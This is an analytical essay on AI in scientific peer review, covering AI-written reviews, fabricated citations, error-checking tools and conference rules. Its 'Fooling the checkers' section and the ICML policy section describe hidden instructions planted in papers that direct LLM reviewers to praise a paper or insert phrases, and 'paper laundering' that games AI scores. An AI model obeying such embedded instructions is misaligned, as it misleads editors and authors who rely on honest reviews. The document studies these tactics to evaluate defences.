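The case for AI help starts with the fact that many human reviews are poor. Thakkar and colleagues cite a 2023 computational linguistics conference at which authors flagged 12.9% of reviews as poor, mostly for vague criticism. They also cite a 2014 NeurIPS experiment in which two committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of the papers. An author who would otherwise get two dismissive sentences may be much better off with a page of specific criticism, even if an LLM wrote it.

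AI reviews may now beat careful human ones as well. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had considered unusually good. The AI reviews came out ahead on every measure King and Worthington could construct. The paper also cites two journal studies with conflicting results. Human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did in a study of 119 BMJ Open articles. In the other study, which covered 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews were AI-written preferred the AI ones on five of seven criteria.

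Commenting on a paper and judging it may be separate skills, which would help reconcile these results with the inflated scores. An LLM can list ten real flaws in a paper and still fail to identify the fatal one. AAAI built its system on GPT-5, one of the models that accepted two-thirds of Verma's manuscripts, so AAAI was probably wise to leave out the score.

A conference also asks several people to review each paper because their mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose three reviewers each misjudge 30% of papers, independently of one another, and the majority decides. The majority will then be wrong about

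3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%

of papers. Now suppose two of the three paste in the verdict of the same LLM. They always agree, so they always win, and the conference makes exactly the mistakes the LLM makes. Even if the LLM were better than any of the reviewers, and misjudged only 25% of papers, the decisions would get worse.

This could affect many papers. If the fully AI-generated reviews at ICLR 2026 had been spread at random, with four reviews per paper, about one paper in five would have had at least two of them. The real loss is smaller than in the example, because reviewers use different models and prompts, and area chairs read the reviews instead of counting votes. But an area chair who sees the same objection in two reviews will take it more seriously, and may not realise that both reviews came from an LLM.

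The economist Alex Imas, whom Emi cites, argues that if LLMs can replace human judgement, conferences should generate the reviews themselves, and that if they can't, a reviewer who submits an AI review has withheld the judgement the conference asked for. He adds that AI reviews will crowd out human ones because they take so little effort, and that checking whether an AI review is right takes as much work as reviewing the paper.

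An area chair can get an AI review for a dollar, so a reviewer who pastes one in adds nothing and takes the place of someone who might have read the paper. This argument applies much less to the ICLR trial, where reviewers had to submit their own opinion before they saw any feedback. A reviewer who writes rough notes and has an LLM tidy them has also judged the paper.

Safety papers probably need that independent opinion more than most. Their reviewers have to judge whether a test of a monitor resembles real sabotage, or whether a conceptual argument is new, and AAAI's respondents found the AI reviews weakest at this kind of judgement. Area chairs would do better to treat an AI review of such a paper as a list of things to check than as another vote.

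For 2027, ICLR has offered AI feedback to authors instead. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026) explain in *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* that authors had a week in September to get comments on their drafts from a Gemini-based tool before submitting. Reviewers and area chairs can't see the comments, so the comments can't sway them. When ICML offered the same tool, 31% of responding authors with experimental results said its feedback had prompted them to run new experiments.

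## Does AI make errors harder or easier to find?

Authors can catch errors while writing a paper, reviewers can catch them while reading it, and software can now catch some too. AI affects all three checks, and whether it helps depends a lot on the kind of error.

### Writing as a check on reasoning

Many researchers discover what is wrong with an argument by trying to write it down. Suppose the researcher with the sabotage monitor begins a sentence with "We counted an attempt as caught if". To finish it, she has to decide whether a warning counts if it came after the sabotage was complete. She may realise that she counted some late warnings and not others, and go back to her 50 transcripts. If she gives an LLM her notes instead, it may finish the sentence with a sensible definition that she never applied, and she will notice the problem only if she remembers how she counted.

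Holzwarth and colleagues, discussing LLM use in biomedicine, warn that authors who only proofread an LLM's output may think less about the argument and leave sloppy reasoning in place. The Transmitter's *Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind* raises the same concern but concedes there is little direct evidence about what happens when scientists hand their writing over to AI.

Authors can also use an LLM without giving up this check. Bayesian Spectacles' *Why Academics Should Use AI for Writing* describes an author who hates the idea of AI taking over the writing, but found that two rounds of ChatGPT feedback on a finished manuscript improved the text tremendously. The post argues that with AI available, authors have no excuse for errors in equations or wrong references. This is one enthusiast's experience with one manuscript, but the approach makes sense because the author does the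 thinking before getting feedback.

The closest experiments on delegated drafting come from medicine. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that the physician could edit before sending. Four of the replies contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty replies unedited, and that 13 to 15 physicians failed to correct the errors adequately. Medical Economics adds that all but one physician sent at least one faulty reply. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

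These numbers don't show how many mistakes the same physicians would have made writing from scratch. A researcher also knows her own experiment better than a physician knows a stranger's message, and has longer to think about it. But a paper contains hundreds of sentences, and she may be just as willing as the physicians were to accept one that sounds right.

Even experts can defer to a wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. It reports that very experienced radiologists got 82.3% of the ratings right when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong, compared with 79.7% and 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists. The suggestions were categories, though, and the review found no study that directly tested whether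 fluent AI text has a similar effect.

People do reject many bad drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) applied an automated checker to 1,570 AI-drafted messages, 132 of which clinicians had used. The used drafts averaged 0.27 errors and the unused ones 0.69. But a few kinds of error were slightly more common in the used drafts. Failures to tell a patient to seek more urgent care were more common by 1.1 percentage points, which is one or two messages out of 132, so that difference may well be chance.

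There is still good reason to expect omissions to get through. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which concerns legal drafting, notes that a lawyer can look up a citation to check that it is real, but nothing in a draft shows that the AI left out a precedent. To find the missing precedent, the lawyer has to redo the research. Similarly, if an LLM drafts the researcher's paper and leaves out the nine attempts her monitor missed, proofreading the draft won't reveal that they are missing.

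LLMs can also damage parts of a document that the author never meant to change. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, simulated long editing jobs in 52 professional fields. The models introduced sparse but severe errors without flagging them, and made more as the work went on. An author who rereads only the paragraphs she wanted changed would miss a wrong number elsewhere, but a program that lists every difference between the two versions would show it in seconds if she ran one.

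### Counting fabricated citations

Fabricated citations provide the best evidence on what gets past authors and reviewers, because anyone can look up whether a cited work exists.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues audited 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central, published from January 2023 to February 2026. Their software compared each reference with the database record behind its identifier and filtered out likely false alarms. It then searched four databases for the references that still didn't match, and classed any it couldn't find in any of them as fabricated. The audit found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 it was one in 458, and in the first two months of 2026 it was one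 in 277.

About nine in ten of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, but some had many more. In a 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated. Each fabricated reference fitted the paper's narrow topic and listed real urologists as authors. Topaz's team suspects that some of the affected papers came from paper mills, businesses that sell low-quality or fraudulent manuscripts. Topaz told ThePrint, an Indian news site, that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged have not been corrected.

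In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated how many references were fabricated without judging them individually. They searched scholarly databases for the titles of 111 million references and measured the share they couldn't find. Such searches always miss some real works, because of garbled titles or gaps in the databases, so Zhao and colleagues used the share from before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess as fabricated.

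By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. Papers in these four collections cited an estimated 147,000 nonexistent works in 2025. Papers with more signs of LLM wording cited more nonexistent works, as did papers by small teams and by authors with few earlier publications.

The two studies' estimates for PubMed Central differ nearly thirtyfold. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample have about 51 references each, so 0.27% comes to roughly 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. At the end of 2025 Topaz's team found 51 per 10,000. The team seems to have checked only references with identifiers, and its filters removed anything doubtful, so it probably missed many fabrications. Zhao and colleagues' figure would be too high if authors had begun to cite more real works that the databases don't list. The true rate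 is probably somewhere between the two estimates.

Fabricated citations also appear in papers at major AI conferences. The detection company GPTZero ran its citation checker on 4,841 of the papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Its staff examined each flagged citation and confirmed 100 fabrications in 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found fabricated citations in about 300 (1.7%) of 17,842 papers from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025.

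Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 NeurIPS citations by what was wrong with them. Sixty-six were complete inventions, and 27 mixed real details with false ones, such as real authors with a title they never wrote. Four had a working identifier that belonged to a different paper, so a reviewer who clicked the link would have found a real paper. One citation credited "Nanda, N. (2023)" with a study of how part of GPT-2 works. That may mean Neel Nanda, who wrote about such topics that year, but no work with that title exists. Another gave its author as "Firstname Lastname" and still got past all the paper's reviewers.

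### What reviewers check

Reviewers evidently don't look up most references. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and estimated that 85.3% of the fabricated citations remained. Their estimate covers only preprints that were later published in journals, and the NeurIPS count similarly leaves out rejected submissions. Some reviewers may have rejected a paper because they spotted a fabricated citation.

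This was already a weak point before LLMs. According to CIDRAP, systematic reviews had found errors in about a quarter of references in medical journals. Checking a few references wouldn't help much either. Suppose a paper has 50 references, one of them fabricated, and three reviewers each look up five at random. Each has a 10% chance of picking the fabricated one, so the chance that at least one of them does is

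1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%.

A fabricated citation in a published paper shows that nobody fixed that reference before publication. Readers can infer little from it about how carefully the reviewers checked the proofs or experiments, which the reviewers may reasonably have thought more important.

A fabricated citation doesn't prove that the author used an LLM. Sharp admits in *In the age of AI, we must double down on the skills* to having copied a reference from a trusted paper without opening the work it named. Anyone who does that can pass on a fabricated citation. Sharp also describes a research team that invented a disease, "bixonimania", and posted two preprints about it to see whether chatbots would repeat the claim. One preprint stated that "this entire paper is made up". The chatbots repeated the claim, and other researchers cited one of the preprints in a peer-reviewed article, which the journal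 later retracted.

A more serious problem is a real paper cited for something it doesn't show. Zhao and colleagues think this is more common than fabricated citations and harder to detect. A safety paper could cite a real study as evidence that a monitoring method works on newer models, when the study tested only old ones. A reviewer who checks only that the study exists will miss the error.

### Does polished wording hide errors?

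Some experienced readers think AI makes errors harder to find. A scientist who supervises early-career researchers finds it twice as hard to spot "the sloppy logic or the missing pieces" in AI-worded drafts (*In which generative AI interferes with scientific training*, Occam's Typewriter, 2026). The scientist adds that trainees used to submit imperfect drafts and learn from the corrections, so they may now also become worse at spotting such problems themselves.

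That is one supervisor's impression. To test it, researchers could plant the same errors in two versions of a paper, one roughly worded and one polished by an LLM, and randomly assign reviewers to read one of them. No such experiment seems to exist. Indirect evidence suggests the effect may be small. The researchers who compared passages for Miletić and Falk found the LLM-polished ones clearer, but hardly more trustworthy. Clearer wording could also make some errors easier to find.

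Readers who are looking for errors can be very good at finding them. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test in which senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors planted in 200 reports, less senior ones caught 80.0%, and GPT-4 caught 82.7%. GPT-4 took 3.5 seconds and cost three cents per report, while the fastest human reader took 25 seconds and cost 42 cents. The errors were common slips, such as confusing left and right, and the readers only had to find them, whereas a conference reviewer also has to judge whether a paper is new and important.

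### What AI checkers find

By 2023, GPT-4 could find some errors in research papers. *ReviewerGPT?* (2023) tested LLMs on 13 short computer science papers, each written for the study with one deliberate error. The LLMs found seven of the errors, according to *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025). Researchers have since tested newer models on full-length papers.

SPOT is a collection of published papers containing human errors that led to a correction or retraction. For *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026), Google selected 26 mathematics and computer science papers from SPOT, which contained 29 errors in equations or proofs. The model Gemini 3.1 Pro found just over half of them by itself. Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which uses more computation on each paper, found 26 of the 29 (89.7%).

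That is an impressive result on published errors, but it comes from the tool's developer and covers only 29 of them. Google left out the other problems, such as duplicated figures, that make up most of SPOT. A model's training data may also have included a retraction notice.

Most other benchmarks use planted errors, because then the researchers know what there is to find. FLAWS, for example, contains papers with inserted errors that invalidate their claims (*Tampered ML*, 2026). In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and tested 12 AI reviewing systems on them. The errors concerned mathematics, numbers, citations and more general matters.

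The choice of model made the biggest difference. Given the same prompt, three leading LLMs differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they found, or nearly 180 of the 357 errors. Readers therefore learn very little from being told that an AI checked a paper unless they also know which model was used.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a separate test with 100 errors planted in ten papers, in which every system had trouble finding omissions. It also cites a similar study by a University of Chicago group, whose best system found 71.6% of the planted errors. Omissions may be as hard for software to find as they are for an author proofreading an LLM's draft.

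Planted errors may also be easier for an LLM to find than real ones. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) notes that when LLMs plant the errors, the errors may be of a kind that LLMs detect easily. A manual audit of its sample found that only 82.5% of the planted errors were actually errors. A perfect checker would flag only those and score 82.5%, so a higher score on such a test isn't necessarily better.

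### False alarms

A checker can find every error by flagging every sentence, so the share it finds isn't enough to judge it. Researchers use two measures:

recall = real errors flagged / all real errors

precision = real errors flagged / everything flagged

The percentages for Google's tool and the Chicago system are recall, the share of errors that a checker finds. Precision, the share of its complaints that are correct, is harder to measure with planted errors, because a complaint about an unaltered passage may be a false alarm or a mistake in the original paper. Someone with the right expertise has to decide which it is. Bianchi and colleagues, who used an LLM to look for errors in published AI papers for *To Err Is Human* (2025), asked another researcher whether several of the proofs they give as examples were correct.

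Precision is easier to measure for citations. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on LLMs could not be traced. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) corrects that result. The software had read the references from PDFs, where an identifier can run into the text after it and stop working. A new audit used source files instead of PDFs and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%.

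Even the new audit's first automated pass wasn't very accurate. It flagged 49 references as missing from the databases or carrying another work's identifier, but only 5 of them were fabricated. It missed 8 other fabricated references because their titles resembled those of real works. Its precision was 10% (5 of 49) and its recall was 38% (5 of 13).

Suppose the chairs of the interpretability workshop had relied on a checker like this for their 801 submissions. With 40 references per paper and the same rates as in İlter's audit, they would have got these results:

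| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated references | 18 | 28 |
| Real references | 156 | 31,838 |

A chair who spent five minutes on each of the 174 flagged references would need about 14 and a half hours to find 18 fabricated ones, and would still miss 28 others. A chair who rejected papers without checking the references could wrongly reject up to 156 papers for fabrication. These rates are only illustrative, since 11 of the 13 fabrications in İlter's data came from two papers, but manual checks elsewhere also found many false alarms. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined 464 suspicious references in computing-education papers by hand and confirmed 30 as fabricated, a precision of 6%.

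Stricter software does better on this measure. CIDRAP reports 91% precision for Topaz's system, though its strictness probably makes it miss many fabrications. That trade-off may suit a conference that rejects papers over citations. An author checking her own draft can tolerate more false alarms because she knows her references and can quickly dismiss most mistaken flags.

False alarms about the science take longer to resolve. A chair can look up a title in a minute or two, but may need an hour to decide whether a proof fails at the step the checker flagged. If the checker is usually wrong, she will soon stop reading its reports, including the correct ones.

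### Fooling the checkers

Authors can also try to mislead an AI checker. A July 2026 Science News story by Ananya was headlined *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*. Some authors have put instructions to write a positive review in their papers, in text that an LLM will read but a person can't see. Most conferences forbid this and reject papers that contain such instructions.

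Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, tested what they call "paper laundering", a simpler trick that breaks no conference's rules. They gave an LLM a paper's source file and an AI review of the paper, then asked it to rewrite the paper. AI reviewers scored the new version 0.45 points higher on average, though nobody had improved the research.

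They also found that AI reviewers often asked the same questions about very different papers. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, whereas the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared in reviews of fewer than 1%. A question that would suit almost any paper isn't evidence that the reviewer has found a problem in the one under review. AI reviewers' scores also agreed with each other much more than with human scores, so a second AI reviewer may well miss the same errors as the first.

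A checker that has to compare a claim with data seems harder to fool. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) took claims from scientific papers and paired each with two versions of a table or figure, one that supported the claim and one altered to contradict it. An LLM then reworded the claims, for example to correct the grammar or to make them sound more cautious or more convincing to reviewers. Eleven openly available models judged whether each table or figure supported the original and reworded claims.

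Rewording rarely changed the verdict much. The share of pairs a model judged correctly fell by at most about seven percentage points, and most changes were too small to distinguish from chance. However, more cautious wording made all 11 models more likely to accept claims, including claims the data contradicted, which they accepted 2 to 9 percentage points more often. Wording meant to impress reviewers had a weaker effect, and if anything made the models more sceptical.

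Part of this shift is reasonable, because "roughly 30%" is harder to contradict than "30%". The shift remained after Wu, Ho and colleagues removed rewrites with such hedges, but they acknowledge that their filter couldn't catch every change of meaning. The models' basic accuracy is a bigger concern than their sensitivity to wording. Even with the original claims, the best model judged both versions of the evidence correctly in only 62% of cases. The models tested were fairly small, and leading ones would probably do better.

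### Which errors are easier to find now

Whether AI makes errors harder or easier to find overall depends on the type of error. The examples in the table below come from the imagined paper on the sabotage monitor. The last column is my judgement, and the evidence for it is thin for code and statistics.

| Type of error | Example | With AI, finding it is |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | The paper cites a study that doesn't exist | Easier |
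| Reference | The study exists but doesn't support the claim | Probably no easier yet |
| Arithmetic | The paper gives 41 out of 50 as 84% | Easier |
| Code | The script counts one transcript twice | Probably easier if the code is public |
| Statistics | The confidence interval is much too narrow | Probably easier |
| Statistics | The researcher tried three prompts and reported the best | No easier |
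| Interpretation | The monitor "reliably detected sabotage" | Probably harder |

Nonexistent references are easier to find because software can look up all 50 references in a paper, which no reviewer will do. But LLMs also produce many more fake references, so readers may still encounter more of them than before. Software also misses some of them. Nine of İlter's 13 fabrications combined parts of real works with false details, and an automated comparison of author names flagged only two of those nine. A person had to read the entries to find the other seven.

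Machines are best suited to checking arithmetic and algebra, because they can recompute the answer. SKEPTHICAL, Zubeldia and colleagues' own system and one of several they tested, uses algebra software to check the mathematics and runs code to check the numbers. It also retrieves cited papers to see whether they support the claims, which could eventually help catch misused references. A checker like this could help a lot with safety papers that contain formal proofs.

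The main advantage of using AI to check code is that the code gets checked at all. Conference reviewers don't have to read supplementary material, and few have time to run someone else's experiment. An AI agent can run it with little human effort, but it needs the code, and companies often can't or won't publish theirs. A model that checks code it wrote may also repeat its original misunderstanding. The benchmarks described here mostly test errors in papers rather than in code, so it is hard to say how often agents would catch a bug like the double-counted transcript.

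A checker can recompute a confidence interval from 41 catches in 50 attempts, but it can't detect from the paper that the researcher tried two other prompts first. She could fix that by publishing a complete log of her runs, which an LLM would make much quicker to search.

AI is most likely to make matters worse with errors of interpretation, because LLMs can strengthen a claim while polishing its wording. Suppose a paper says its method "reliably" detects sabotage because it caught 41 out of 50 staged attempts by one model. A checker that compares this sentence with the results will confirm that 41 out of 50 is 82%. Whether the result justifies "reliably" depends on how much the staged attempts resemble real sabotage and how harmful a missed attempt would be. The paper may discuss neither, so a reviewer may have to think of both questions herself.

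## Do rules on AI-assisted writing work?

Reviewers need time to think of the right questions themselves, and venues are trying to save them time with rules about AI. Some venues forbid AI wording, some punish particular conduct, and some limit how many papers a person can submit. Others ask editors to reject bad work however the author produced it.

The choice matters because a rule can block a good paper and let a bad one through. The table compares two imagined papers. In the first, the careful researcher has an LLM write up her work on the sabotage monitor. In the second, a researcher misreads an agent's results but describes them in his own words.

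| Rule | Her paper | His paper |
|---|---|---|
| No AI wording | Rejected | Goes to reviewers |
| Disclose AI use and answer for false content | Goes to reviewers if she discloses | Rejected if someone spots the false claim |
| A limit on papers per author | Goes to reviewers unless she is over the limit | Goes to reviewers unless he is over the limit |
| An interview about the paper | Goes to reviewers | Probably rejected |
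| No bad prose | Depends on the LLM's writing | Depends on his writing |

### The NeurIPS ban on AI wording

The NeurIPS 2026 position paper track let authors use AI in their research but required people to write the final paper, with AI limited to copy-editing and similar minor work. Authors had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule. The chairs argued that LLM text can differ from what its authors meant, and that authors who submit it leave reviewers to check it. They accepted that a careful author might verify every line, but a reviewer can't tell that author from a careless one.

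The ban doesn't seem to have discouraged many people. NeurIPS introduced it for 2026, but the share of submissions in which the detector Pangram flagged at least half the passages more than doubled in a year.

Before enforcing the rule, the chairs tested Pangram on twelve uses of AI, with GPT-5.5 working on ten short passages from 2022 papers:

| How the chairs classed the use | Uses they tested |
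|---|---|
| Clearly allowed | Proofreading; light copy-editing |
| Borderline | Heavy copy-editing; reorganising an argument; alternating AI and human edits; translation |
| Clearly forbidden | Writing from a one-sentence plan; changing the claims or reasoning; writing a new passage; AI text with minor human edits |
| Diagnostic | Adding leftover chatbot phrases to human text; completing a half-written passage |

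Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden uses and none of the permitted edits. But a detector that flags none of ten copy-edited passages could still wrongly flag as many as 26% of such passages overall. The chairs acted only on high scores for the whole paper, so scattered false flags wouldn't get a paper rejected. A paper could still be wrongly rejected if its author's style triggers the detector on every page.

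The chairs then sorted the submissions like this:

| Detector score | Further condition | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | Rejected without appeal | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had submitted several solo papers or had another desk rejection | Rejected without appeal | 79 |
| 50% or more | The authors denied using AI or didn't declare it | Rejected without appeal | 22 |
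| 80% to 90% | None | Rejected unless the authors supplied evidence | 123 |

In all, the chairs rejected 178 papers (18.4%) immediately and left another 123 (12.7%) in doubt. They were cautious in one respect, since they scored the papers in windows of about 100 words, which gives lower scores than Pangram's usual setting. With these shorter windows, three of their ten test papers written entirely by ChatGPT scored below 90%. The criterion in the second row of the table is less cautious because it counts an author's other desk rejection, which may justify a closer look but doesn't show who worded this paper.

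The 123 papers' authors had until 15 June to send a version history with two checkpoints, one from before the LLM worked on the text and one from just after. They also had to show that the LLM had added no new substance and that people had checked its edits. An author who drafted in a file without a version history could have obeyed the rule but been unable to prove it. The chairs don't seem to have published how many authors appealed or how many succeeded.

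### How many honest authors did NeurIPS reject?

PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector* summarises one rejected researcher's complaint that nobody had established how often the detector, Pangram, errs on papers like these. The researcher ran Pangram on papers by the track's chairs and got scores of 24% to 69%.

All of those scores are below 80%, so under the chairs' thresholds these papers would have gone to reviewers, unless a paper scored over 50% and its authors had denied using AI. The scores are also hard to interpret, because the ban didn't apply to those papers and the chairs may have used an LLM on some of them.

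The chairs did have a control group, the 159 FAccT papers from 2022, none of which scored 50% or more. At the highest plausible false-alarm rate p, such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)¹⁵⁹ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 1.9%.

Among 969 submissions, that would be about 18 papers. The actual number of papers wrongly rejected despite no LLM use is probably much lower, because most rejections required a score of at least 80% and Pangram almost never flagged older abstracts in Nakajima and Mizuno's tests.

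But the FAccT papers were written before ChatGPT, so none had the LLM copy-editing that NeurIPS allowed. The control group therefore doesn't measure how Pangram treats authors who used an LLM within the rule. Apart from the chairs' ten passages, the evidence on this is worrying. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* found that Pangram flagged most lightly edited abstracts, though at a looser threshold. Dudík cites a test of five detectors on 50,156 peer reviews, in which the detectors often classed human-written reviews as LLM-written after an LLM had polished them. Requarth adds in *What a Better AI Detector Doesn't Fix* that nobody knows exactly how Pangram performs on people writing in 2026, many of whom have absorbed the way LLMs write.

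Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of the 969 papers had received only the copy-editing that the rule allows. NeurIPS would have unfairly penalised or threatened six of them if 2% scored 80% or more, and 60 if 20% did. The complaint is therefore a weak defence of most of the rejected papers, since false alarms can't account for 178 rejections, but a strong defence of authors who used an LLM as the rule allowed. The appeals could help settle the matter, because each complete appeal pairs a Pangram score with a record of how the author wrote the paper. NeurIPS therefore has good reason to publish the outcomes.

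No published evidence shows that the ban improved reviewing. It must have saved time, since 178 papers with three reviews each would have needed 534 reviews. Many of those papers would probably have been rejected anyway, if they resembled the heavily flagged ones at the interpretability workshop. But no reviewer read them, so nobody knows how many were good. The chairs could have estimated this by sending a random 20 of them to reviewers who didn't know their scores.

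### ICML's two policies for reviewers

ICML banned reviewers from using LLMs in 2025, then surveyed past reviewers before setting its 2026 policy. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) report in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* that about 40% of respondents strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred allowing LLMs. About 40% said that losing LLM help with writing would hamper them and might make them stop reviewing.

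ICML offered two policies on LLM use in peer review. The conservative one prohibited all LLM use. The permissive one let reviewers use an LLM to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Authors could insist on the conservative policy if they were willing to follow it in their own reviewing, and they did so for 29% of main-track papers. The organisers never assigned the conservative policy to reviewers who had asked for the permissive one, so reviewers who broke the ban had little excuse.

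To catch violations, ICML hid text in each paper's PDF instructing any LLM that read the file to include two phrases in its review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000. They estimated the chance of even one false accusation across all the reviews under the ban at 1 in 10,000, and a person checked every flagged review.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* reports that 506 ICML reviewers broke a ban on LLM use in 795 reviews. Of those reviewers, 398 were reviewing on behalf of their own submissions, and ICML desk-rejected those 497 papers. It also deleted the 795 reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used an LLM for more than half of theirs. Area chairs then had to find replacements. Co-authors of the 497 papers lost their submissions even if they knew nothing about how a colleague had written a review.

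This evidence is far stronger than a detector score, but the method catches only the most careless violations, in which a reviewer gave the PDF to an LLM and copied its answer. About 63% of ICML's nearly 18,000 reviewers were under the ban. In Dudík's survey, which excluded the people ICML had caught, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM. If the respondents were typical, about 2,400 reviewers broke the ban without being caught, nearly five for each one caught.

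The ban reduced reviewers' use of LLMs. Among reviewers whom ICML assigned to a policy at random, Pangram classified 48% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the permissive policy. In the survey, 91.5% of reviewers allowed to use LLMs reported doing so, about four times the share under the ban.

The ban didn't measurably improve the reviews, though. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers it had randomly moved to the ban and 26.5% of those that stayed under the permissive policy. Area chairs rated the reviews slightly higher under the permissive policy, by 0.08 points on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, and adjusting for length halved that gap. The gap disappeared when Dudík compared reviews of the same paper by randomly assigned reviewers. Area chairs may miss errors in a fluent review, so their ratings are an imperfect measure of quality. A ban may still be worth keeping because some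 authors don't want anyone to feed their unpublished work to an LLM.

Hidden instructions probably won't work for long. Some survey respondents called the method "already obsolete" because reviewers and newer models can get round it. It can also hurt innocent authors. NeurIPS also used hidden instructions in 2026, and The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences’ use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* describes how they misled a reviewer named Auer. He converts PDFs to Word files, which makes some of the instructions visible. He initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the instructions, and changed his mind only after he found the same thing in a second paper.

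Many respondents wanted conferences to judge reviewers by the reviews they submit rather than the tools they use. Reviewers who admitted inappropriate use often blamed their workload or said they hadn't known which uses were allowed.

### Disclosure and public names at ICLR

ICLR's 2026 rules came closer to judging people by what they submitted. Authors and reviewers could use LLMs if they disclosed it, and they were responsible for the output. ICLR treated invented references and false claims as breaches of its ethics code and desk-rejected papers that contained them. It also desk-rejected papers for extensive undisclosed LLM use. Reviewers who posted invented references or false claims could have their own submissions rejected.

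ICLR used detectors only to choose which papers its area chairs should examine. It acted only if a chair found concrete evidence, such as a reference to a work that doesn't exist. This is much safer for honest authors than acting on a detector score alone, but a chair has to examine every flagged paper, and the process misses papers that lack substance but contain nothing false.

ICLR's rules were already in force when reviewers wrote the 2026 reviews, 21% of which Pangram classed as fully AI-generated. So the rules didn't stop reviewers from having AI write entire reviews. They may have reduced the number of false statements, but ICLR had no comparison group to test this.

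ICLR also publishes every paper it reviews, including the rejected ones, under the authors' names once the anonymous review process ends. The organisers argue that people who ask for a reviewer's time should be willing to put their names on the work, even if it is rejected.

The rule probably doesn't deter many people, because ICLR has always had it and still attracts plenty of bad submissions. Papers that Pangram classed as fully AI-generated were at least as common at ICLR 2026 as papers scoring 100% were at the NeurIPS datasets track a few months earlier. The two measures aren't identical, and the venues attract different papers, but nothing here suggests that publishing names keeps AI-written work away. Dudík cites a survey of over 2,000 machine learning researchers in which respondents thought open review could help deter such work, but their opinions don't measure the rule's effect.

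### Asking authors about their papers

The journal TMLR has tried a more direct test of whether authors can answer for their work. For two weeks in August 2026, its co-editor Nihar Shah picked ten submissions heading for desk rejection and invited their authors to talk. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, says that one team withdrew, one author was too busy and another didn't turn up. Shah spoke to authors from the other seven papers, including students, independent researchers and a university teacher. He asked basic questions, such as what a symbol meant or which part of the paper supported a claim in the abstract, and harder ones about the design of the experiments. For three papers, the authors couldn't answer even the basic questions. Shah also found a serious error in a main result of one paper, which its author then admitted.

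TMLR rejected all ten papers. Since Shah chose papers that already looked bad, the trial can't show how often interviews would expose a paper that looked good, or how often an honest but nervous author would fail. To measure either, he would also need to interview some authors with accepted papers.

From January 2027, TMLR will require interviews for some submissions before they go to reviewers. Its *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) explains that an automated system will ask the questions, because there are too many papers for editors to do it. An author might be able to get her answers from an LLM, which would be harder on a call with an editor. Still, an interview tests whether she understands the paper, which detectors and disclosure forms can't do. Interviews would suit conceptual alignment papers especially well, since an author who can't explain a step in the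 argument has nothing else to offer.

### Limits on the number of papers

Many venues have decided that they can't judge how authors use AI and have limited submissions instead. TMLR introduced an annual submission quota for each author in June 2026 because its submissions were growing rapidly.

The effect of a quota depends on how the venue counts papers with several authors. Suppose each author may submit four papers a year and a lab has five members. If a paper counts against everyone named on it, the lab can submit only four papers when all five members are named on every paper, but 20 when each member submits alone. This rule encourages people to drop co-authors, who might have caught a mistake. If a paper counts only against the person who submits it, the lab can submit 20 papers with all five names on each.

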